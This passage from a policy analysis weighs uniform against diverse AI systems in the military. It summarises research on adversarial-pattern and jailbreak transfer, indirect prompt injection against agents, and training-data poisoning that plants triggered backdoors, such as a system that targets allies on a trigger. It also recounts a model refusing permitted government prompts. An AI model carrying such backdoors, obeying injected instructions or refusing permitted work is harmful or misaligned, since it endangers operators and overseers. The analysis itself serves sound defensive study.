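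Diversity clearly helps only against technology attacks. Birman and Schneider therefore recommended a uniform system with automated diversity, in which software randomly rearranges each copy's internal layout. An attack written for one copy will then usually crash another instead of taking control of it. On an office computer a crash is better than a takeover, but as Schneider noted, command and control can't tolerate crashes either.

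Bruce Schneier, who helped write the 2003 warning, moved toward the same position in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He thought that one operating system locked down by experts was far more secure than two set up by less skilled people, and that having two kinds of system was little better than having one.

The reply relied on a belief that badly configured systems were the main problem in 2007, and the workshop had no data to confirm it. Its participants also expected attackers to turn to software bugs once configurations improved. A monoculture is most vulnerable to such bugs, so the reply would become weaker after that shift.

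In military AI, the case for variety depends on the layer. Access rights and the list of tools an AI agent may use are part of the platform's setup, which one expert team can handle better than ten separate teams. The case for variety is strongest at the model layer, because a blind spot in a trained model is an error in the program itself.

### A thousand drones

Suppose a military has 1,000 drones that all run one vision model. An enemy who finds an exploit for it can defeat all 1,000. If the military instead divides the drones equally among four models, the exploit defeats the 250 drones with the model it was made for. It may also work on the other 750, depending on transfer, the success against one model of an attack developed against another. With a transfer rate *t*, the expected loss is

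250 + 750 × *t*

At 60 percent transfer, this comes to 250 + 450, or 700 drones. Splitting the force four ways saves 300 drones, fewer than the 750 one would expect from counting models alone.

The military also has to test four models with the budget it would have spent on one. Say that an enemy has a 20 percent chance of finding an exploit for a model that got the whole testing budget, which makes the expected loss 0.2 × 1,000, or 200 drones. With a quarter of the budget per model, suppose the enemy's chance against whichever one it studies rises to 40 percent. The expected loss is then 0.4 × 700, or 280, so the split has made things worse. To reduce the expected loss, the split must not make each model more than 1.43 times as easy to break (1,000 ÷ 700). The limit depends on transfer:

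| Transfer | Expected loss from one exploit | Splitting helps if each model becomes less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 250 | 4 times as easy to break |
| 30% | 475 | 2.1 times |
| 60% | 700 | 1.4 times |
| 90% | 925 | 1.1 times |

An enemy with enough resources to study all four models gains even more. If it has an independent 40 percent chance of breaking each one, it has an 87 percent chance of breaking at least one, and the expected loss from using one exploit rises to about 610.

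The chance of keeping enough working drones matters as well as the expected losses. Suppose that an exploit works on either all drones with a given model or none of them, and that an exploit that defeats one model has a separate 60 percent chance of defeating each of the other three. It then defeats all four 22 percent of the time (0.6³). If the military needs at least 250 working drones, it falls short 20 percent of the time with a single model, but only about 9 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.22) with four less-tested models, as long as the enemy studies just one of them. If it needs 500, the risk with four models rises to 26 percent, while the risk with a single model stays at 20 percent. Splitting the force therefore makes it more likely that some drones keep working, but less likely that most of them do.

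### How often attacks transfer

Researchers have measured transfer between vision models by developing a visual pattern that fools one model and then trying it on others. *AdvSerial* (2026) did this with pedestrian detectors, most of them from the popular YOLO family. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) used drone images of vehicles and three detectors that combine ordinary and infrared images. The last column below applies the 1,000-drone formula to their results, assuming that the drones' other three models resist the pattern as well as the models tested in these papers.

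| Pattern developed on | Tried on | Success | Expected loss out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO pedestrian detectors | A detector with an older two-stage design | 4–30% | about 280–475 |
| YOLO pedestrian detectors | A detector with a transformer design | 16–62% | about 370–715 |
| The transformer detector | YOLO pedestrian detectors | 74–75% | about 805–810 |
| Each of three vehicle detectors | The other two | 59–91% | about 695–930 |

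(The formula assumes that an exploit always works on the model it was made for. These didn't, so the losses are somewhat too high.)

Patterns made for the transformer detector worked well on YOLO, but patterns made for YOLO often failed on the transformer. An enemy who knows this will study the transformer first, so averaging transfer between the two detectors over both directions understates the danger.

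On the vehicle images, an enemy would have lost little by studying the wrong detector. The detector that was hardest to fool misread 64 percent of the images with a pattern made for it, and 59 and 64 percent with patterns made for the other two detectors. Distance, dust and viewing angle may reduce these figures in the field.

Two models can also share a backbone, the part that first processes an image. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found that attacks transferred between models with the same type of backbone even when the models did different jobs, such as finding objects and tracing their outlines. Transfer was weaker between different backbones. This supports the warning by Feldman and colleagues that adapted models keep the original's weaknesses. They add that an enemy can download a public model and look for those weaknesses at leisure.

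Attackers can exploit language models differently, by hiding instructions in an email or file that an AI agent reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models this way. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus worked on the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time, but those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, never worked on Opus.

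That sample included only 44 attacks on Opus, and competitors could reuse a trick that had worked elsewhere, which may have inflated transfer. Still, the pattern is discouraging for a military that wants weaker models to back up its strongest one, because an enemy who can beat the strongest model probably has an attack that works on the backups too.

Similarity between two models is a warning that one attack may work on both. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 20 open models using jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Whenever two models represented text in very similar ways internally, jailbreaks transferred well between them. But jailbreaks also transferred well between some dissimilar models, so a buyer can reject a pair of models for being too similar but can't approve a pair just because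 they differ.

### Retraining and common teachers

A military could try to get variety cheaply by training the same model several times. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this with 150 small language models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took the 10 percent of jailbreak prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on another from a separate training run with the same data. The prompts worked only about 7 percent less often on the second model, and 8 percent less often when the training data also differed.

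The most effective of the 91 attack types was less stable, staying the same for both models in only 27 percent of pairs. So retraining gives little protection against an enemy with a large collection of attacks, and somewhat more against one who has to rely on a single attack. The models had a billion parameters at most, and much larger ones may behave differently.

Companies can also make their models more alike without meaning to, because they often train a model on the answers of a stronger one, called a teacher. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) counted how many distinct attacks it took to break every model in a group, before and after the models learned from the same teachers.

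| Group | Original models | After training on DeepSeek-R1's answers | After further training on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models from five developers | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Five Qwen models and one Llama | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |

Even the original eight models required fewer than eight attacks, and the true numbers may be lower, because the search could have missed attacks that break more models at once. In a third group of ten small models, the number of attacks needed to break most of the group fell by 15 percent after such training, while the models' individual resistance fell by only 5 percent. A military that tested each model separately would have missed most of the change.

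### What transfer does to testing

Transfer also helps the defender's testers, who can try every attack that beats one of their four models on the other three with little extra work. The models therefore don't need completely separate testing programs. But when attacks transfer often enough to save much testing, using different models also gives less protection.

Nobody has measured how much easier a model is to break when it gets a quarter of the testing. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of levelling off. If weaknesses are that plentiful, even the full testing budget would leave most of them in place, and dividing it among four teams would reduce security only slightly. However, many of the successful attacks used the same trick. One set of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of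 the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A large team that found and blocked that trick early would have removed a serious weakness, while four small teams might each have missed it.

### Poisoned training data

An enemy can also create a weakness by poisoning a model's training data, which means planting documents that teach the model a harmful behavior. If the behavior appears only in response to a particular trigger, ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a military system that works normally in testing but targets allied forces when the trigger appears.

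Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that it takes about as many documents to poison a large model as a small one. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and taught some of them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred planted documents were too few, but about 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the planted text was 0.00016 percent of the total.

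Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and a more complicated one might take more documents to plant. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a planted behavior would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) did test this, with models that carry out computer commands. In models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the planted behavior survived clean later training. Without the trigger, it appeared in at most 0.06 percent of responses, and the models' general test scores were within a point of normal. But the planted material made up 0.1 percent of the training data, about 600 times the share in Souly and colleagues' largest models. The two studies therefore don't show that 250 documents would be enough to compromise a finished military system.

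Poisoning especially weakens the case for variety. If four companies train on the same public web pages, the same planted documents can enter all four models. One trigger may then work on the whole force, in which case splitting the 1,000 drones among the four models would save almost none of them.

A military's own data can cause the same problem. Souly and colleagues found that when they adapted a finished model to a new task, the number of planted examples also mattered far more than their share of the data. They note that outside contractors often supply the data for this stage and that an enemy might infiltrate them. If one contractor labels the drone images for all four vision models, an enemy has to infiltrate only that contractor.

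### Different models with parts in common

Models from different companies also run on software and chips that the companies didn't make. In December 2021, programmers learned of a serious flaw in Log4j, a free library that programs use to record events. Log4j was in thousands of products from unrelated companies, and many of their customers didn't know they were using it. In 2024, an engineer noticed that logins on a Linux computer were taking half a second too long and traced the delay to a backdoor in a common compression tool. Someone had spent more than two years winning the trust of the tool's volunteer maintainer in order to plant it.

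Competing companies' chips can share a weakness. The Spectre flaws, which researchers disclosed in 2018, affected processors from Intel, AMD and Arm because all three used the same general technique of running instructions before knowing whether they were needed. Many competing AI models run on Nvidia chips, so a flaw in those chips could affect models that have nothing else in common.

Schneider adds that an attacker who breaks the software that lets many servers run on one machine gains control of all of them, and that a successful technical standard is a kind of monoculture, because every product that follows it inherits its mistakes. The common data layer of the US Army's NGC2 system could expose every division to the same mistake.

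Finally, different systems may depend on the same signal. The American Excalibur artillery shell steers by GPS. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in 2024 that its success rate in Ukraine fell from 70 percent to 6 percent within about six weeks, as Russia adapted its jamming. Guided bombs and rockets from other manufacturers also lost accuracy, because they used the same satellites. Buying from more manufacturers would not have helped, but using a different method of navigation might have.

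### Decoys and camouflage

An enemy can deceive a model without access to it or its data by changing what its sensors detect. Armies deceived human observers in the same way long before AI. During the 1999 war over Kosovo, Serbian forces put out dummy tanks for NATO pilots to bomb. NATO first estimated it had destroyed about 120 tanks and later reduced the figure to 93, while *Newsweek* reported that investigators on the ground had confirmed only 14.

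In 2022, according to the *Washington Post*, wooden decoys of American HIMARS rocket launchers in Ukraine drew at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russian drones spotted the decoys and passed their locations to ships in the Black Sea. The ships could not see the targets and relied on the same drone data, so different software on each ship would not have exposed the fakes.

Camouflage aimed at machines can look absurd to people. In 2023, satellite images showed car tires on the wings of Russian bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, later said that many computer-vision models have trouble recognizing an aircraft with tires on its wings. A human analyst would still recognize the aircraft. No public measurement shows how many missiles the tires have misdirected, if any.

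Paul Scharre describes a more complete test in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers spent several days training a detector to recognize US Marines as they walked around, then challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. Some somersaulted toward it, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The detector missed all eight because it had learned what walking people look like.

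A second kind of sensor can expose some decoys. But in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, one pattern fooled all three vehicle detectors most of the time, even though they combined visible and infrared images. The check is more independent if a separate model examines each type of image and a person investigates any disagreement.

### When the centralized defender does better

A single shared system is the better defense when the enemy's easiest way in is a badly configured machine, because one expert team can fix the configuration everywhere. It is also better when the same exploit would work against several different models anyway, provided that the military puts the money it saves by running one system into testing.

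Secrecy can also favor using a single model. Feldman and colleagues suggest that models developed in a secure environment may be harder to exploit but cost more. A military that can afford one private model might have to adapt public ones if it wanted four, and an enemy could study its own copies of those public models.

The biggest advantage of a uniform force is speed of repair. Briesemeister, Dawson and colleagues built a system, described in *Homogeneity as an Advantage* (2010), in which computers running the same application share what they learn about an attack and respond together. Suppose a military can repair its drones in two days if they are all one model, but needs a week if there are four models. An exploit that works on all 1,000 drones in the uniform force causes 2,000 drone-days of exposure, while one that works on 700 drones in the mixed force causes 4,900.

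AI may speed up both attack and defense. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, worries about models such as Anthropic's Mythos as potential cyber weapons. If such models make exploits easy to find, it becomes more practical for an enemy to find a separate one for each of four systems. The defender can use the same models to find and repair flaws first, and has less to search if there is only one system.

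Fast repair is most valuable in a long war, where each side keeps adapting to the other. It helps much less against an enemy who has saved one exploit for the opening hours, because the war may be decided before the repair arrives. A military that mainly fears a surprise attack therefore has more reason to use several different models than one that expects years of fighting.

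## Losing a shared network or supplier

A force can also lose a shared system because the network that carries it goes down or the company behind it stops supplying it, even if the system has no dangerous flaw and no enemy has attacked it. In July 2025, Ukrainian troops lost their main internet connection for about two and a half hours. In 2026, the Pentagon banned the only frontier AI model on its classified networks and was still replacing it more than six months later.

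### Ukraine without Starlink

Ukrainian units use tens of thousands of terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to stream drone video and talk to headquarters. On the evening of July 24, 2025, the service failed around the world. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that it was down along the entire front and that crews were flying combat missions without a video feed. SpaceX blamed internal software that runs the core of its network. That software was a single point of failure for every terminal, so spare terminals could not restore the connection.

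All four layers depend on the network, which is separate from them. A platform like DELTA can run perfectly on its servers and still be useless to a battalion that can't connect to it. Oleksandr Dmitriev, the founder of a Ukrainian system that collects video from thousands of drone crews, said afterwards that commanding units through cloud services was a huge risk. He called for local communications that work without the internet.

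The front did not collapse, but the outage was an easy test. It was short and came late in the evening, most pilots controlled their drones by direct radio or cable, and Russian units with smuggled Starlink terminals presumably lost their connection too. An enemy who caused such an outage would attack while it lasted.

### How the Pentagon came to depend on Claude

The Pentagon's loss of Anthropic's Claude was much slower. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used special versions, called Claude Gov, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it got a contract worth up to $200 million.

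Anthropic's rivals had not caught up on classified work by February 2026. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a Pentagon official conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because other companies were "just behind" in specialized government uses. At about the time of the ban, US Central Command was using Claude through Maven in the air campaign against Iran. According to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026), this helped the command generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

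### What each side wanted

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began negotiating over putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

The court order quotes emails in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's limits on the use of Claude. Anthropic did not think Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and it thought AI enabled surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when writing existing law. Amodei wrote that the limits came from knowing how the models fail, not from second-guessing military operations. He also offered several times to help move the work to another vendor.

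Emil Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a war, that its terms restricted the military beyond what the law requires, and that it had demanded a role in approving operations. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. In the memo, he also accused the company of growing hostile in the press and of questioning the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

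If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, his objection is serious, since a military can't wait for a company to answer the phone during a missile attack. AFPI, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, argued more generally that a company can't become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". In that sense, a vendor's limits on use give it some control over the machines, as well as creating a supply risk.

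On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, a law for essential industries, to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the military six months to phase them out, and on March 3 Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. The threat to compel Anthropic suggests how dependent the department was on Claude, because it would have had little reason to force the company to supply something it could get elsewhere.

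### Whether Anthropic could have switched Claude off

SpaceX runs Starlink itself, so when its software failed, service stopped everywhere. A model on a classified network is different because the customer has its own copy. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model after delivery. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing the two restrictions in the contract.

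The government then dropped the claim about a shutdown and argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. That argument is harder to dismiss because developers can't patch Claude as they would ordinary software. They must train a new model to replace the old one, so each upgrade requires trusting the supplier again. The department and its cloud providers test every new version, but such tests can miss a behavior that appears only after a trigger. However, any vendor could plant such a behavior, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other "black box" models, relying instead on its distrust of Anthropic.

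A model can also be unavailable for a particular job because it refuses to do it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. Claude Gov had fewer restrictions. Testers can look for refusals before a model is deployed, but they may not anticipate every request that will come up in a war.

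A military that loses its model supplier therefore still has its copy of the model, but without new versions and expert help, that copy gradually falls behind.

### Two court rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the first designation in March and struck it down on August 27. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. She added that the Pentagon could still choose another vendor.

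The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in her dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

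On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Going into December 2026, one designation was void and the other was still in effect.

### The migration

The department would have faced much the same technical problem if Anthropic had gone bankrupt. On March 5 its chief information officer gave every part of the department 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products. Users thought this was too fast. Capacity, a telecommunications news outlet, reported estimates of up to 18 months, mostly for retraining tools, rebuilding the connections between Claude and other software, and rechecking that each system worked. Air Force Times (2026) reported in March that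 some users were delaying the removal, while others were preparing to switch back once the dispute ended.

On September 10, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved, that Maven had switched "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). By this account, the migration missed its deadline but took far less time than users had feared. Michael also said that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" and that this was a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the model might have fallen behind its competitors.

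The 90 percent figure calls for caution because Michael is defending his own policy and didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. A task may also count as moved once another model answers the prompts, even if nobody has checked the new answers as thoroughly as the old ones, a step included in the users' 18 months.

It is also unclear how good the replacements are. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster, but they were presumably comparing new models with a Claude that the department had stopped upgrading. An unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, such as the lack of access to email, so the comparison is weak evidence about the replacement models.

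In late October, Toh and Mullins wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026) that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. However, much of their evidence that the military was struggling to remove Claude dates from March, so it doesn't contradict Michael's figure for September. A published comparison of the old and new models on the same military tasks would help show whether the replacement is adequate.

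### Changing the model and keeping the platform

Maven's users kept the same platform while its models changed. Anthropic had not supplied the map, the data feeds or the tools for ordering a strike, so these could stay in place while Palantir connected other vendors' models. This may be why Maven finished switching months before the rest of the department, although its wartime priority could also explain that.

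This is evidence that a shared platform can make models easier to replace, but it doesn't show how to replace the platform itself. Toh and Mullins point out that Palantir owns Maven and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers funded its development. The project survived the loss of one main supplier when Google left in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir took over Google's contract. But Maven was a small program then, and it has since replaced several of the older tools that its users might otherwise go back to.

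Four things make a supplier easier to replace, and Claude had more of them than Maven does:

| What helps | Claude, as a model in Maven | Maven, as a platform |
|---|---|---|
| A standard interface | Palantir's software accepts other models | Data feeds, models and users all connect through Palantir's own software |
| Data that the customer keeps | The records were never Anthropic's | The military would have to move the records and rebuild the links between them |
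| A tested substitute | None on classified networks at first | None in use on a similar scale |
| Trained users | Same screens, different answers | Everyone would have to learn a new program |

A standard interface helps less in replacing an AI supplier than in replacing an ordinary software supplier. Two models can accept the same request and return answers in the same format, yet an instruction written for one may produce the wrong result from the other. Engineers can redirect requests to a new model quickly, but someone has to retest every important task.

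The substitute therefore has to be ready before the loss. The Pentagon cleared other companies for its most secret networks on May 1, two months after the ban. If one of their models had already been running there and been tested on the same tasks, commanders could have switched within days and known roughly what to expect. Keeping a spare ready means paying for a second model and retesting it with every upgrade.

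The original model may not have met this standard either. An Anthropic official told Washington Technology that the company had never validated Claude for compiling target lists (*The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*). Without a good measurement of the old model, nobody can show that a new one is an adequate replacement.

Users also need practice with the backup model. Staff who have worked with one model for a year have learned when to distrust it, and they will have to learn this again with a model that makes different mistakes. The Pentagon appears not to have published how much money or staff time its migration took.

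### Several vendors on the same cloud

Michael's remedy is to have many models. Kane and Chaudhry write that the number of frontier AI vendors on the most secret networks rose from one to eight on May 1, and warn that the Pentagon did not expand its capacity to test models to match. The Pentagon also requires units to adopt new models within 30 days of release, which leaves little time to find out how a substitute fails.

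The eight companies are not interchangeable. Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026) lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. NVIDIA is best known for chips, and the last three matter here mainly as cloud providers, which rent out the computers that models run on. A model from one of the other companies may depend on several firms on the list.

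The protection from using several vendors depends on what those vendors share. Suppose three models are each unavailable 1 percent of the time. If their outages are independent, all three are down together for about half a minute a year. But if half of each model's downtime comes from one cloud provider that hosts all three, they are all down together for about 44 hours a year. Adding a fourth model on the same cloud would barely reduce that time. Moving one of the three to another provider would reduce it to about 26 minutes.

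A similar failure occurred on the public internet on November 18, 2025, when Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and carries their traffic, distributed a faulty file to its own machines. ChatGPT and Claude, which come from competing companies, both became unreachable for many users, although the models themselves were working. Models on classified networks don't use Cloudflare, but they still depend on whatever hosts them.

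Losing a shared chip supplier is a less urgent risk. If Nvidia stopped selling chips, those already in data centers would keep working, so a military would have months or years to adjust. But it would struggle to add computing capacity or replace broken equipment, and switching to another model that runs on Nvidia chips wouldn't help.

The Pentagon can reduce its dependence on any one cloud, because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle are all on its main cloud contract. It would have to run its main model and the substitute on different clouds and check that each model keeps working when the other's cloud is down. Even then, an outage of Maven itself would cut its users off from both models.

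The Senate bill that Vincent describes would require large AI contractors to report incidents that affect the availability of their models. Those reports would help the Pentagon learn from outages, but the Pentagon also needs to know in advance which suppliers its contractors share. SpaceX, for example, supplies both Grok and satellite internet, so a military in a dispute with the company could lose both at once.

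## Failures that come from having many systems

A force that runs several separate systems is less likely to lose them all at once, but it can fail in ways that a force with one system can't. Suppose one company writes a brigade's air-defense software and another writes the software that tracks its drones. If the two systems' clocks differ by a few seconds, a fast drone may appear on the combined map as two aircraft, one friendly and one unknown. If the air-defense software can't read the drones' identification signal, it may classify them as hostile. Each company may also assume that the other's software warns drone crews before a launch, in which case nobody warns them. Failures like these could easily happen. At the US Army's desert test in July 2026, some drones weren't connected to NGC2, the Army's new command-and-control system, so it presumably couldn't show where they were.

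Testing each product separately won't reveal such problems, and the number of combinations to test grows quickly. Ten systems that all exchange data form 45 pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2), and 20 systems form 190. After updating one of the ten, engineers have to retest its nine links. A common data standard reduces this work because each system then needs only one interface. But in two programs that follow the standard, "unknown" may still mean "not yet checked" in one and "checked, with no reply" in the other.

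### Two helicopters over Iraq

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people on board. The aircraft belonged to the same task force, which kept Iraqi aircraft out of the area to protect the Kurds. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review of the military's investigations, shows how the fighters, the helicopters and the radar plane that directed them each followed their own procedures:

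1. The daily flight schedule listed the helicopters' flights "as required", without times, because their plans often changed.
2. The fighters were supposed to search the zone by radar before any other aircraft entered. The Black Hawks were already inside, and the F-15 pilots didn't know it.
3. The crew of the radar plane, an AWACS, knew that the helicopters were flying east into the zone. One controller on board handled aircraft on their way to and from the zone, and another handled aircraft inside it. The helicopters were on a different radio frequency from the fighters, so they couldn't hear them.
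4. The F-15 pilots detected two aircraft on radar and queried them electronically, but got no consistent reply. They twice told the AWACS about the unknown contacts. Nobody on board told them about the Black Hawks.
5. Each pilot flew past the helicopters once, probably too fast and too far away to see their markings. The lead pilot mistook them for Iraqi Hinds and asked the other pilot to confirm. The other pilot answered "Tally two", and later said this meant only that two helicopters were in sight. The lead pilot took it as agreement.
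6. An officer on the AWACS had the authority to stop the attack. The rules required the pilots to report an unidentified aircraft to this officer, but they didn't. The officer overheard them anyway, was considering whether the helicopters were bait for an Iraqi trap, and didn't expect the pilots to fire so soon.
7. Each pilot fired one missile.

The Black Hawks were also using the wrong identification code for the zone. The head of the Air Force's investigation blamed this for the missing reply, but GAO disagreed. With the settings the pilots described, some of their queries should have produced a reply whatever code the helicopters used. A later Air Force analysis couldn't explain why none came.

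Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organizational scholar, argued in *Friendly Fire* (2000) that each unit had gradually adapted the written rules to its own work. This was harmless while the units rarely met, but when they did, each expected the others to follow the original rules. Snook also found that the helicopters had stayed on the first controller's frequency after entering the zone, and that responsibility on the AWACS was spread among so many people that nobody took it.

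The task force already had a common chain of command, so centralizing authority wasn't enough to prevent the shootdown. Starting the next day, commanders put the helicopters' flight times on the schedule, gave them radios that could reach the fighters, painted white stripes on their rotor blades and required a spoken check of each aircraft's identification equipment. These changes helped the units share information without making their aircraft more alike. The case therefore supports sharing data and communications, but it provides little evidence about whether everyone should use the same software.

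Better communications might not have been enough, either. About a week earlier, F-15 pilots had at first ignored an AWACS officer's order to break off an interception. An Air Force official counted more than 130 mistakes behind the shootdown, so nobody can say how much of it came from poor coordination. But the operation had completed more than 50,000 flight hours without a major accident, which suggests that a gap between organizations can stay hidden for years.

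### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two accidents early in the Iraq War are harder to classify, because the Patriot air-defense system suffered from both poor connections and a shared flaw. Early on March 23, 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. On April 2, as The Register (2004) recounts, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Fox News describes a third incident, in which a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

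According to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the Tornado appeared on the battery's screen as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the crew. The crew queried it electronically and got no reply. The aircraft met all the criteria for such a missile, so they fired, as their rules for self-defense allowed. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that the Tornado was destroyed only three minutes after it was classified as a missile.

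The shared flaw was that those criteria were too broad. Programmers had written them to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they also fit a jet descending to land. Any battery with the same settings would presumably have classified the Tornado the same way.

FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the battery was also operating autonomously, without its communications equipment, which was still on its way to the Gulf. A suspected power failure had also disabled the Tornado's identification equipment, although it seemed to the crew to be working normally.

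The British inquiry didn't say how much each problem contributed. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* reproduces the inquiry's list of eight contributory factors, which includes the classification criteria and the battery's autonomous operation as separate items, along with training, rules of engagement and aircraft routing. Caplin (2004), the British defence minister responsible, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. A later FlightGlobal article says that autonomous operation resulted in the wrong classification, but the inquiry's list doesn't establish that link. With a working radio, the computer would have used the same broad criteria, but someone elsewhere would have had a chance to recognize the Tornado and stop the launch.

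American investigations divided the blame differently. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command emphasized the Tornado's failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined all three incidents. According to SpaceNews, it found that Patriots had too much autonomy, the systems for identifying friendly aircraft performed badly, and the military couldn't combine Patriot data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as calling the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise" and wondering why nobody had properly fixed it.

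Better connections or narrower criteria alone might have saved the Tornado, but these public findings don't show whether either would have. The battery had a particularly bad combination of layers, because it shared its classification program with other batteries but had no shared picture of the sky that could have revealed the program's mistake. The broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles can't explain the loss of the F/A-18. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes a false ballistic-missile track in that case, probably caused by electromagnetic interference.

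The crews also shared a weakness. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused mainly on ballistic missiles had weakened the skills operators needed to keep track of other aircraft. Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles in the invasion, so two of their 11 successful engagements were against friendly aircraft, which matches the 18 percent rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

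The British *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* attributes part of the investigation's delay to difficulty getting American technical data in a format that British systems could use.

### Why extra safeguards can backfire

After the Black Hawk shootdown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that a series of human, procedural and technical safeguards had failed. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, has questioned whether adding safeguards makes a system safer. His paper *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) gives three reasons why more guards might not make nuclear sites safer.

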